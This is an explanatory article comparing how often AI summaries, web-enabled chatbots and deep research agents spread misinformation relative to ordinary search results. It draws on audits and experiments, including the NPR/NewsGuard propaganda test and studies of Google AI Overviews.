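# Do AI research assistants spread more or less misinformation than web search?

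## The tools compared and the ways they can mislead

A web search engine answers a query with a ranked list of links. For most of the web's history, people usually looked things up by skimming the titles, opening a page or two and working out the answer themselves. Since the mid-2020s, many have instead read an answer written by an *AI research assistant*, which is any system that searches the web and writes an answer from what it finds. Comparing how much false information people take away from these assistants and from lists of links is harder than it looks, because the tools fail in different ways and a way of counting errors that suits one may make no sense for another.

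*Misinformation* means any false or misleading claim, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. An invented quotation from a minister and a wrong opening time for a museum both count.

The older tool is the *results page*, the ranked list of links without any AI text. Three kinds of AI research assistant now compete with it. An *AI summary*, such as Google's AI Overviews, is an AI-written answer above the links on a search page. A *chatbot with web access*, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, can run searches before it answers. A *deep research agent* runs many searches over several minutes and writes a long report with citations. The boundaries between these tools are shifting. In July 2026, Google's chief executive said in the company's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that it had recently combined AI Overviews with AI Mode, its more conversational form of search.

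AI summaries probably reach the most people. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 by Google's count, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and the Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI's count may include one person several times, through separate accounts, devices or browser cookies. The ChatGPT and Gemini totals also cover every use of those products, so they don't measure how many people use them for search or deep research. OpenAI did report earlier in 2026 that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in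 a year.

Surveys come closer to what people actually do. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults. Its *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60% ever read AI summaries in search results, 30% did not and 10% were unsure. ABC News reported that 49% of adults had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. About four in ten used one to search for information, according to the Social Science Research Council's digest of the findings. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter used one every day and 13% used one for news. Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10%, according to Reuters Institute figures cited in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

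AI assistants have not replaced web search. Google said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years, as Tasneem Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Many people now use both, often on the same screen.

### One question, four tools

NASA's crewed Artemis II mission, which launched in April 2026, was a flyby, planned to loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Someone might ask "did Artemis II orbit the Moon?" or "how long did Artemis II orbit the Moon?" The second is a *leading question*, one that takes a false claim for granted. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected summaries for trending Google queries in March and April 2026. One included the false but low-stakes claim that Artemis II orbits the Moon, and cited pages that described a flyby.

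To produce a results page, the search engine finds matching pages in its index, ranks them and shows a title and short extract for each, without writing an answer. The Artemis query would probably bring up NASA's pages along with news stories, some of which use "orbit" loosely. The person would have to pick a link, read the page and decide what the answer is.

Google shows AI summaries for only some searches and does not fully publish its criteria. Xu and colleagues got a summary for 13.7% of their 55,393 queries, but half of the queries concerned sport, so that figure is a poor guide to Google searches in general. For queries in question form, the figure was 64.7%. Queries that began with "did" produced a summary 39.8% of the time, and those that began with "how" did so 84.3% of the time. If that pattern carries over to the Artemis example, the leading version of the question is about twice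 as likely to bring up an AI summary as the neutral one.

When a summary appears, a custom version of Google's Gemini model has written it from retrieved pages, working with Google's ranking system and Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The summary links to a median of eight sources, and the ordinary results appear below it.

A chatbot with web access gives a written reply instead of a ranked list of pages. According to Popular Science, it interprets the question, retrieves relevant pages and writes a reply. It may split one question into several smaller searches and combine the results, which Google calls "fan-out" in Gemini. It may also skip the web and answer from its training data. That would matter a good deal for a question about Artemis II, because training data that ends before April 2026 covers only the plans for the flight.

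A deep research agent repeats the same loop many times. It plans, searches, reads, and searches again based on what it has read. After several minutes it produces a report in which the orbit question might take up one sentence in a hundred.

### Where a falsehood gets in and where it drops out

All four tools depend on what is on the web. A *data void* is a topic on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones fill the results. Artemis II is not a data void, but a new rumour about a town councillor might be. Users can easily see on a results page that sources are scarce, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together an answer and present it confidently, as Popular Science notes. A leading question can also skew results at the search stage, because a search for the length of an orbit tends to favour pages that mention an orbit. Wider retrieval helps counter these problems, because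 an agent that runs thirty searches has more chances to find the mission plan than a hurried person who runs one.

The next difference is who chooses among the pages. An AI tool can cite sites from outside the top search results. Nearly 30% of the domains that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overview citations were absent from the first page of results for the same query. The tool may choose a little-known site because its text closely matches the question, which helps if the site belongs to a spaceflight specialist and hurts if it belongs to a content farm. With web search, people choose from the results page themselves. They can notice that two sources disagree, but they can also click on whichever title agrees with what they already thought.

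Only the AI tools write an answer, and this step can do more to help or mislead the reader than any other. A model can turn "loop around" into "orbit", blend two missions or drop a qualification. It can also hide a disagreement between sources. One AI Overview in the same collection gave 2024 as the year of Dan Levy's film *Good Grief*, but a reader of the cited pages could have seen 2024 on Netflix's and 2023 on *The Hollywood Reporter*'s.

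Yet the writing step also allows a *debunk*, a response that says a false claim is false. If someone asks how long Artemis II orbited the Moon, a chatbot can begin by saying that it never did. A ranked list can correct the person only if one of its pages contains the correction and the person reads that page. As another safeguard, Google ties its summaries to retrieved pages, and argues that AI Overviews therefore generally don't make things up the way other AI systems do. It also withholds summaries on sensitive topics, but unevenly, showing them for 7.5% of the politics queries and 26.6% of the health queries.

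A citation lets the reader catch the error, because the linked page describes a flyby. But it also makes a wrong sentence more believable, because the claim appears to come from the page's publisher. Chatbots do not always supply links, and the relevant detail is not always visible on the linked page.

Readers can miss caveats in an answer and corrections on pages they don't open. Google hides the end of long summaries behind a "Show more" button, so some readers may never see a caveat placed there. Deep research reports are long, and few people will open forty links. Many open none even after a short answer. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, tracked the browsing of a panel in the United States and Great Britain and found that 34.1% of sessions with a standalone assistant contained no other web step, compared with 19.5% of the same people's search sessions. This is weak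 evidence of trust, because people may bring different tasks to a chatbot and the tracking software did not record mobile apps.

### Kinds of error

The same wrong sentence can have quite different causes, and the remedies differ too.

Some falsehoods are already in the source an assistant cites. Xu and colleagues broke their AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. Popular Science reported this as 11 percent of "results". An assistant that repeated the magazine's version, with a link, would represent its source accurately but still pass on the mistake. The average summary held about thirteen claims, roughly 1.4 of them unsupported, so the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim is probably far higher than 11%.

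A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that the AI system itself introduces. The Artemis orbit is one example. Another summary in the collection said that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale at AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. Xu and colleagues confusingly label such claims "omitted", meaning that they are missing from the sources. Such a claim may still be true. Of the 11.0%, only 4.1 percentage points were claims that a cited page contradicted or on which the cited pages conflicted. The retrieved text did not address the rest.

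Outdated information can pass a test of whether sources support an answer. An AI Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars ceremony, but the page it cited for that time was about the 2025 ceremony. The researchers' scheme graded the claim as vaguely supported, so it counted as consistent.

Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot answers the leading question about Artemis II with the correct length of the whole mission and never mentions that there was no orbit. Every fact in the reply is correct, so an auditor checking it sentence by sentence will find no errors, but the reader still comes away with a false belief. Any one link on a results page may also omit the crucial fact, but the next link may include it.

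### Four rates, and which of them a list of links can have

Studies of these tools report percentages that sound alike and measure different things.

| Rate | What it measures | Results page | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate | Share of questions for which a tool shows a falsehood without challenging it | Yes | Yes |
| Answer accuracy | Share of answers that are correct when someone checks them against the facts | No | Yes |
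| Support rate | Share of an answer's statements that the pages it cites back up | No | Yes |
| False-belief rate | Share of users who hold a false belief after using the tool | Yes | Yes |

A list of links gives no answer of its own, so there is nothing to grade for accuracy. It also has no support rate, because it makes no statements with citations attached. Researchers could grade the answer a person puts together from the links, but the score would depend on both the person and the list. A finding such as "the chatbot got a fifth of its answers wrong" therefore can't be compared with search until someone has measured what search shows people, or what they believe afterwards.

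Support also differs from accuracy. The assistant that repeats Popular Science's error has full support for a false claim, while the Coachella summary lacks support but might be right. A high support rate is still useful because readers who check the sources will find the answer's claims there, but it doesn't measure whether those claims are true.

The exposure rate applies to both kinds of tool, but it is harder to define for search. A chatbot gives a single reply, which the user presumably reads. A results page offers ten or so links, and a researcher has to decide whether a falsehood on the seventh linked page counts as "shown" to someone who opened only the first. Counting every linked page makes search look much worse than counting only the pages the user opened.

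### From falsehoods on the screen to false beliefs

Exposure matters mainly because of what people go on to believe. A simple formula connects the two, for a group of people who each ask one question:

B = e·a + (1 − e)·r

Here B is the false-belief rate, e is the exposure rate, a is the share of people exposed to a falsehood who accept it, and r is the share of people not exposed who still end up wrong. People in the r group may have arrived with the false belief and found nothing to change it, misread a good page, or given up before finding one. A debunk does not count towards e, because the tool has challenged the claim, and if it works it lowers r.

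Take some invented numbers. A chatbot shows an unchallenged falsehood for 10% of questions, 80% of the people who see one accept it, and 5% of everybody else ends up wrong anyway:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.080 + 0.045 = 12.5%

Search, equally invented, does so for 15% of questions. Its users are warier, so only 40% accept what they see, but more of the others fail to find the right answer, 10% in all:

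0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.060 + 0.085 = 14.5%

On these figures the chatbot does better. Now let the searchers be warier still, so that only 20% accept a falsehood:

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.030 + 0.085 = 11.5%

Search now leaves people with fewer false beliefs than the chatbot does, although it still shows them 50% more falsehoods. The two tools leave equal numbers of false beliefs when about 27% of searchers accept what they see. An audit of outputs therefore cannot determine which tool leaves fewer false beliefs without some estimate of how readily people believe each one.

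In the 14.5% case for search, 8.5 points come from people who never saw an unchallenged falsehood but still didn't get to the truth. For the chatbot, 8 of the 12.5 points come from falsehoods on the screen. A study that counted only falsehoods in the output would therefore miss more than half of the problem with search and about a third of the problem with the chatbot. Real values of r could be larger or smaller than these, but there is no good reason to assume they are equal for the two tools.

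The formula tracks quantities but doesn't explain how people are persuaded. The values of its variables will also vary with the topic and the wording. For instance, people who ask leading questions may be more likely both to see a falsehood and to accept it.

### Worse than what?

A tool can be worse than search and still be much better than looking nothing up. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 20% of people hold some false belief before they consult anything. The chatbot that leaves 12.5% of people wrong is slightly worse than search, which leaves 11.5% wrong, but both greatly reduce the false belief. If only 8% were wrong to begin with, both increase it. This second case is realistic for an obscure rumour, because most people have never heard of it and may first come across it through the search itself.

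Trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared chatbots with both web search and no research. In AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, 2,858 people in the UK rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. Each then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. The other two topics served as a control. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, most clearly on the researched topics, and by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The trials could have compared the two tools without the control topics, but it would have been much harder to tell whether the improvement came from the research or from answering the same questions twice.

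## How often ordinary web search misleads

In AISI's trials, people believed fewer false claims after using a search engine. But *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reported that in five experiments in the United States, people who searched online to check a false news story became more likely to believe it.

### Searching to check a false story

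The experiments ran from late 2019 to late 2021. The researchers picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and, in most of the experiments, sent them to participants within two or three days of publication. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Fact-checks rarely exist for stories this new, so the researchers hired professional fact-checkers to rate the same articles and used their most common verdict to decide which ones counted as false.

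Two of the experiments compared two groups, one told to search and one given no such instruction. In the other three, people rated an article, then searched and rated it again.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in share rating false articles true | Change in share rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles | Same people, before and after | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
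| 3. Articles from experiment 2, months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, June 2020 | Same people, before and after | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
| 5. New articles, late 2021 | Separate groups | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

In the first experiment, the 5.7-point increase was a relative increase of 19%, so roughly 30% of people believed the false articles without being told to search. The instruction to search produced about one extra false belief for every 18 ratings. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched to "false or misleading".

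Searching also raised belief in true articles, which makes the result less bleak but harder to interpret. The gap between belief in true and false articles widened slightly in experiments 1 and 5 and narrowed in the other three. These changes were calculated by simple subtraction and may be noise. In the final experiment, belief rose most for true articles from low-quality sites, by 23 points, compared with 9 points for true articles from mainstream sites. One plausible explanation is that people who don't know a site are somewhat reassured when they find the same story elsewhere, whether or not the story is true.

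In the final experiment, participants installed a browser plug-in that recorded their top ten Google results. The researchers graded the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, and counted sites scoring below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in the false article rose among people who got unreliable sites for at least a tenth of their links. People who saw only highly rated sites were no more likely to believe the false article than those who hadn't searched.

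This pattern suggests that poor search results misled participants, but it can't prove that they did. Participants wrote their own queries, and those who got poor results tended to have lower digital literacy and may have differed in other ways from those who got good ones.

It is also somewhat uncertain which articles were false, because the fact-checkers' agreement was only 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but lost statistical significance in two of the four experiments they rechecked. Every participant had also just read the article in question, so the experiments measure search as a way of checking a story. They are much weaker evidence about someone who starts with an open question, such as whether Artemis II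 orbited the Moon.

### How the wording of a query changes the results

About 9% of queries in the final experiment were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of that gap exists because searching for a headline tends to return the article itself, but with the original article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

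One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the participants' queries that used the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searching for it favoured pages that repeated the story. Low-quality sites often reprint one another's articles, which can make it look as if several publishers have confirmed a false claim. Some publishers also deliberately promote distinctive phrases.

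Pasting in a headline is the riskiest way to search, but on the figures above, headline and address queries together account for only about a quarter of the queries that returned an unreliable site.

Borrowing a headline's words in less obvious ways also seems to matter. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 queries about false articles from the same experiment. People who ended up believing an article had used more of its headline's words in their queries. People who recognised that the article was false had run more queries, 1.82 on average against 1.53, and later queries tended to return better-rated sites.

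Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that the problem is how people search rather than searching itself, which goes a little beyond their evidence. Their reanalysis covers only people who searched, and those who copy a headline may already be more inclined to believe it. They also ran an experiment in which 200 Americans checked false articles, most of them with a search tip displayed. The tips did not measurably improve the quality of the search results. Of those advised to read all the results before writing a query, 78% identified the false article, compared with 60% of those who got no tip, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers did not test the difference. Everyone in the experiment could search, so it did not measure whether searching itself helped or hurt.

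### Experiments in which searching helped

Other researchers have found that searching the web can reduce false beliefs. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, studied a widespread false claim in Japan that Zainichi Koreans, who are long-term Korean residents, made up more than 20% of people on welfare. The real figure was about 1.7%. In October 2015, one group searched for evidence on this claim and another searched about an unrelated one. In the first group, 26% believed the welfare claim, compared with 38% in the second.

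Among people who disliked South Korea, 26% still believed the claim after a relevant search, compared with 50% without one. The researchers had expected search to entrench the belief in this group. However, searching slightly worsened the group's feelings towards South Koreans. Participants had to search for at least five minutes, which is probably more effort than most people make.

Smaller or less direct tests had similar results. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people believed misleading videos less after searching. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate AI-written answers, some of which contained deliberate errors. People shown search results and people who ran their own searches both rated the false answers as less accurate than a control group did. The latter group also rated the true answers as more accurate.

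The findings most likely conflict because the studies tested different kinds of claims. Official statistics could settle the Japanese welfare claim, and Nahar and colleagues used general questions and avoided polarising topics. A day-old story from a fringe site may have no rebuttal anywhere. A story's age can't be the whole explanation, however, because Aslett and colleagues found nearly the same effect months after publication. Many false stories are never fact-checked.

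No independent group among these has repeated the original design and tested the same effect. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a companion paper led by Aslett, also reports that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news, but it comes from the same line of research.

A lack of good pages can be a useful warning. In *From initial acceptance to reflective adjustment*, an interview study of Taiwanese adolescents, one boy said he searched for a suspicious story and found it only on "some weird blogs", not on any major news site. That made him look further, and he found an explanation that the story was fake. People in the American experiments may have seen similar pages and taken them as confirmation.

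### How much false content results pages carry

Most audits of web search use a script that enters a query in a clean browser and saves the first page of results. *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job* (Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2021) tested five search engines this way with six queries linked to conspiracy theories, using servers in California, Ohio and London. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (Kuznetsova, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) audited a single query, "ukraine biolabs", in four languages. The query refers to the false story that the United States was funding laboratories in Ukraine to develop weapons or research COVID-19.

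Two other studies better reflect what people really search for. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension to save the Google results that American volunteers saw around two elections. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media.

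| Searches | Date | What counted | Google | Bing | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flat earth" and "illuminati" | March and May 2021 | Results that argued for a conspiracy theory | None | About 25–50% | Highest of the five engines |
| "Ukraine biolabs", four languages | June 2022 | Results that repeated the story without debunking it | 33% | 44% | 70% |
| Volunteers' everyday searches | 2018 and 2020 | Results pages with at least one unreliable news site | 2.05% and 0.72% | – | – |
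| Queries shared on social media | October 2023 to September 2024 | Results pages that a model classed as low-quality data voids | 0.44–1.16% | – | – |

These figures differ mostly because the studies used different queries and counted different things. The conspiracy queries were chosen to turn up misinformation. The volunteers' searches are the best guide to everyday exposure, although a site's overall reliability doesn't show whether a particular article is accurate. The biolabs figures include pages that mentioned the story without taking a side. On Google in English, 20% of results promoted it and 77% debunked it.

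How often web search misleads depends heavily on the search engine. Google returned almost no conspiracy-promoting pages for any of the six queries in 2021, while DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which partly rely on Bing's results, resembled Bing. For *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025), Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues ran queries from Britain, France and Germany on LGBTIQ+ issues between April and June 2024. Yandex and Mojeek, a small British engine, returned over eight times as many results from low-credibility sites as Google and Bing. The choice of engine made the most difference, followed by whether the query was neutral ("gay rights") or hostile ("gay agenda"). Google has over 90% of the market in many countries, so its results are the relevant baseline for most people.

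Google's advantage doesn't hold in every language. For the biolabs query in Russian, 64% of Google's results promoted the false story, largely because so many of them came from Russian state media.

Results in the 2021 audit also varied by topic. Searches for "qanon" returned mostly debunking pages on every engine except Yandex. Searches for "9/11" usually returned few conspiracy pages, but on Yahoo the share approached half in some rounds. No engine returned a page that debunked the 9/11 theories. Ordinary accounts of the attacks describe what happened without rebutting the theories, so someone who had come across a theory elsewhere would have found no rebuttal.

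Google once showed a banner on some bad results pages, warning that the results might not include reliable information on the topic. In October 2023, the banner appeared for only about 0.02% of the social-media queries. The researchers' model flagged 29 to 58 times as many pages as the banner did. By September 2024, the banner no longer appeared in their sample, although average result quality had barely changed.

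Evidence on health searches is patchier. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) examined breast-cancer searches on TikTok. Possible misinformation made up 54.1% of relevant results when people noticing symptoms used the language of alternative medicine, and 6.3% to 7.1% when the wording was clinical. Even a search for "evidence-based breast cancer recovery" returned possible misinformation in 15 of 55 relevant results. TikTok's videos differ from the content on the wider web, so these percentages don't apply to Google, but wording affected results on both.

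*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites earlier work that found conventional search engines 50% to 70% accurate on yes-or-no health questions. That range depends on how someone turned the pages into an answer. *The Reliability Gap* rates web pages on rosacea, a skin condition, using DISCERN, a quality checklist for health information. Google's pages averaged 3.33 out of 5 and Bing's averaged 3.13, but these scores don't show what share of the pages' claims were false.

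### From the links on the page to the links people open

People don't read the whole results page, and their choices can make their exposure to misinformation higher or lower than an audit implies. In the browser-extension study, Robertson and colleagues found that unreliable news sites made up 2.03% of the average participant's clicks from Google in 2020, although only 0.72% of results pages contained one. In 2018 the two figures were much closer, at 2.36% and 2.05%.

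Everyday search led most people to very little unreliable news, but a few sought out or accepted far more than the average. In 2020, about 7% of participants accounted for 90% of the clicks from Google to unreliable news. Strong Republicans generally clicked on more of it than strong Democrats did, although Google did not show them more of it in their results.

Misinformation in search results does not seem to lower people's trust in the accurate results around it. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* reports this finding from three experiments with mock Google pages.

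Nearly all of this evidence comes from pages of links without an AI summary. The five American belief experiments ended in 2021, and Rönnback and colleagues, who collected data in 2024, counted only the ranked links. Someone who searches Google now may read an AI summary first and never reach the links these studies examined.

Even on the older page, opening a second link can make a large difference. Suppose a page of Google's English results on the biolabs story had ten links, two promoting the false story and eight debunking it. Someone who opened one link at random would have a 20% chance of reading a page that promoted the story. For someone who opened two, the chance that both promoted it would be only about 2%. An auditor who checked whether the results contained any link promoting the story would record exposure every time. Someone who read only an AI answer drawn from the same ten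 pages would have no second page to correct it.

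## Tests that put the same questions to AI tools and search engines

The most direct way to compare AI tools with web search is to ask both the same questions and grade what they return. Grading is the hard part, because a chatbot gives one answer while a search engine lists many pages that may contradict each other.

### Thirty questions about foreign propaganda

In July 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had recently spread. They asked about each narrative in two ways, for a total of 30 questions. In June, Russia had shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts had blamed Ukraine, so one test question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Every chatbot identified the false premise, and Gemini added that the claim came from a Russian disinformation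 campaign.

The NPR test put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, which produced 180 chatbot answers and 120 results pages. Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo also showed a total of 62 AI summaries. These counts come from Abu-Fadel (2026), *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, an article that began as an AI draft.

NPR graded each AI answer as a debunk if it challenged the false narrative, a fail if it did not challenge it at all, and muddled if it fell in between. One reply from Meta AI shows why a middle grade is useful. It attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI later added a caveat that it could not confirm the numbers, but did not correct the false claim.

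| Tool | Outputs | Failed to challenge the falsehood | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (6.7%) | About three quarters |
| Results pages | 120 | 18 (15%) | – |
| AI summaries | 62 | A higher rate than results pages | More than half |

The remaining chatbot answers, about 18%, were muddled. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, was still impressed, and compared the chatbots to a class in which three quarters of the students got the answers right. He often starts with a chatbot on unfamiliar subjects, partly because it can find debunks in other languages that someone searching in English would probably never see.

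The poor result for AI summaries combines products that performed very differently. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and did badly on most of those. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing and DuckDuckGo, which few people use, supplied 35 of the 62 summaries, so the group's failure rate is a poor guide to what Google's users see.

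Bing returned links for all 30 questions but wrote summaries for fewer than 15, so the summaries and links were also tested on different sets of questions. If the questions with summaries were harder, the summaries would look worse than the links even if the two were equally reliable. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that had summaries.

The figure for results pages is also an average. Earlier audits found that some search engines return several times as much false content as others, so the rate on Google alone could be well below 15%, or above it. All the figures are based on only 15 narratives, so a few unusual ones could change every rate in the table.

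Google disputed the method, calling the queries "rare" and saying that many of the failed responses still gave people useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made similar criticisms. The first objection is fair, because the researchers chose questions about known falsehoods, so 6.7% and 15% don't measure the share of everyday searches that mislead. But the test does represent searches by people who have just heard a rumour and want to check it.

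The choice of narratives may also have made the chatbots look more accurate than they are. NewsGuard, which regularly audits chatbots with falsehoods from its records, had already identified all of these claims as false. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have found that language models do better on narratives that a fact-checker has addressed. The chatbots might therefore do worse on rumours that nobody has examined yet. Search engines might also do worse, since they would have fewer corrections to rank.

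### One sound link is enough to pass

Google's second objection, about context and links, raises a more serious problem. NPR failed a results page only when all the relevant links on it gave false information, so one accurate link was enough for a pass, even if it sat below several false ones. That link did not have to debunk the claim about Ukraine. A page could pass because of an ordinary news report about the shelling of the monastery that never mentioned the claim.

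That rule is lenient toward search engines. A chatbot had to challenge the falsehood in its own text, and a useful link under a bad answer did not count. Scoring either tool by a different rule would change the comparison.

| A results page fails if... | A chatbot answer fails if... | Results pages | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| every relevant link is false (NPR's rule) | it never challenges the falsehood (NPR's rule) | 15% | 6.7% |
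| every relevant link is false | it is anything short of a debunk | 15% | About 25% |
| no link debunks the falsehood | it is anything short of a debunk | 15% or more | About 25% |
| any relevant link is false | it never challenges the falsehood | 15% or more | 6.7% |

Search does better in the second row only because chatbots are judged by a strict standard and search by a lenient one. In the third row, both are judged by the same standard, and either might do better. Every page that failed under NPR's rule would also fail under this standard, because a page with only false links has no debunk on it. Some of the pages that passed would fail too, but NPR's counts don't show how many.

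Another approach is to ask what happens to a person who opens one relevant link at random. On the 15% of pages that failed, that person always reads something false. On the other 85%, the risk is the average share of relevant links that are false, which can be called *m*:

risk = 0.15 + 0.85 × *m*

For a reader who opens a single link, the risk would be 23.5% if 10% of the relevant links on the passing pages were false, and 40.5% if 30% were. At about 12%, the risk would match the 25% of chatbot answers that fell short of a debunk. Search would therefore need a smaller share of false links than that to beat the chatbots, even if every muddled chatbot answer counts as a failure.

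A more persistent reader would do better than NPR's rule suggests, because someone who finds only dubious sites can rephrase the query and try again. Some of the 18 failed pages would then be only a first attempt. In the experiment that Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed, people who recognised a false article had run more queries. Chatbot users can also ask follow-up questions, but the test graded only the first reply.

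NPR's rule favours search, so the chatbots' lead over results pages is probably real for questions of this kind. The same leniency makes the AI summaries' poor results harder to interpret. If NPR had graded the summary and links together by the rule it used for links, a page with a bad summary at the top would have passed as long as it had one sound link. That link would not help someone who stops reading after the summary.

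### Conspiracy theories in summaries and links

Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre for automated decision-making and society, searched Google for two topics in January 2026 and examined the summaries and links together (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*). The older topic was "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate. The newer was the "15-minute city", a planning idea that puts daily services close to people's homes and that some people believe is a plot to monitor and confine residents.

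For each topic, the team wrote general queries, such as "15-minute cities", and queries in the language of believers, such as "15 minute city segregation", for a total of 118. A program ran them from Sydney twice a day for a week and collected 1,342 AI summaries (Parker, 2026, *Conspiracy Theories on Google*). The team then picked 80 summaries at random and recorded whether each one ignored, mentioned, debunked or promoted the conspiracy theory.

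None of the chemtrails summaries promoted the theory. Of the 40 summaries about 15-minute cities, five (12.5%) presented the conspiracy theory as one side of a legitimate debate. This sample is very small, and the program repeated every query up to 14 times, so some of the 40 summaries may have been near copies of one another.

None of the five summaries stated outright that the theory was true. Google's summary for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" described critics as focusing on "the control aspect", "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Critics do make this complaint, but the summary omits the lack of evidence for the alleged plot. NPR's grades would probably reflect this omission, because they depend on whether the tool challenged the falsehood.

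Summaries for believers' queries generally debunked the theories, but Kasianenko and colleagues found the debunking cursory. The summaries often called a theory "misinformation" without saying why. Such a summary would pass most audits, but it may do little to persuade someone who already distrusts official sources.

Among the ordinary links, believers' queries returned more news and social media, including YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, while general queries returned more government pages. Parker reports that 46 sets of chemtrails results included a 2012 question on the European Parliament's website that repeated several of the theory's claims. The answer that refuted them was behind a separate, easily missed link. Researchers would count this page as sound if they graded links by the site's reputation, but probably as false if they graded the text on the page.

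The published accounts give the percentage of AI summaries that promoted a conspiracy theory but not the percentage of links that did, so readers can't tell which is worse. The accounts do show that the wording of a query affects both. This is unsurprising, because Google told the researchers that it tries to match web content to the words of the query in AI Overviews, as it does in ordinary search.

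Google's behaviour, or the method of measuring it, may also have changed within a few months. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) summarised a talk on the project's earlier chemtrails work. In that work, believers' and general queries returned much the same links, mostly from reputable sources, and the AI summaries usually contained no explicit challenge to the theory. On that evidence, the links were safer than the summaries in 2025. By January 2026, the summaries for believers' queries more often included attempts to debunk the theory.

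### Health questions and simulated readers

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) used 150 questions, such as whether vitamin D can cure COVID-19. All had yes-or-no answers, which made grading easier. The questions came from a public research competition on health misinformation, 50 each from 2020, 2021 and 2022, and the organisers had set the correct answers according to medical consensus.

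The researchers sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 results. Software picked out the most relevant passages from each page, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, classified them as answering yes, no or neither. The researchers also put the questions to seven language models, which had to answer only "yes" or "no". Four were OpenAI models, including GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3. The others were Google's Flan-T5, a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and a medical variant of that Llama model.

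The language models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for the search engines. Much of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted a page with no clear answer as a failure for search, while the models had no way to decline to answer. Among search results that did give an answer, 80% to 90% were correct.

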